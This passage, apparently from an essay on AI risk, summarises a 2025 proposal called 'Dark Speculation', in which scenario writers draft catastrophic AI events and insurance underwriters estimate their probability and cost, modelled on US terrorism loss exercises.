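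None of these formats can cover an event that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It proposes that one group regularly write detailed scenarios and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. The US government has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. A detailed scenario gives underwriters a specific event to analyse, but the probability they assign to it will still come largely from judgement.
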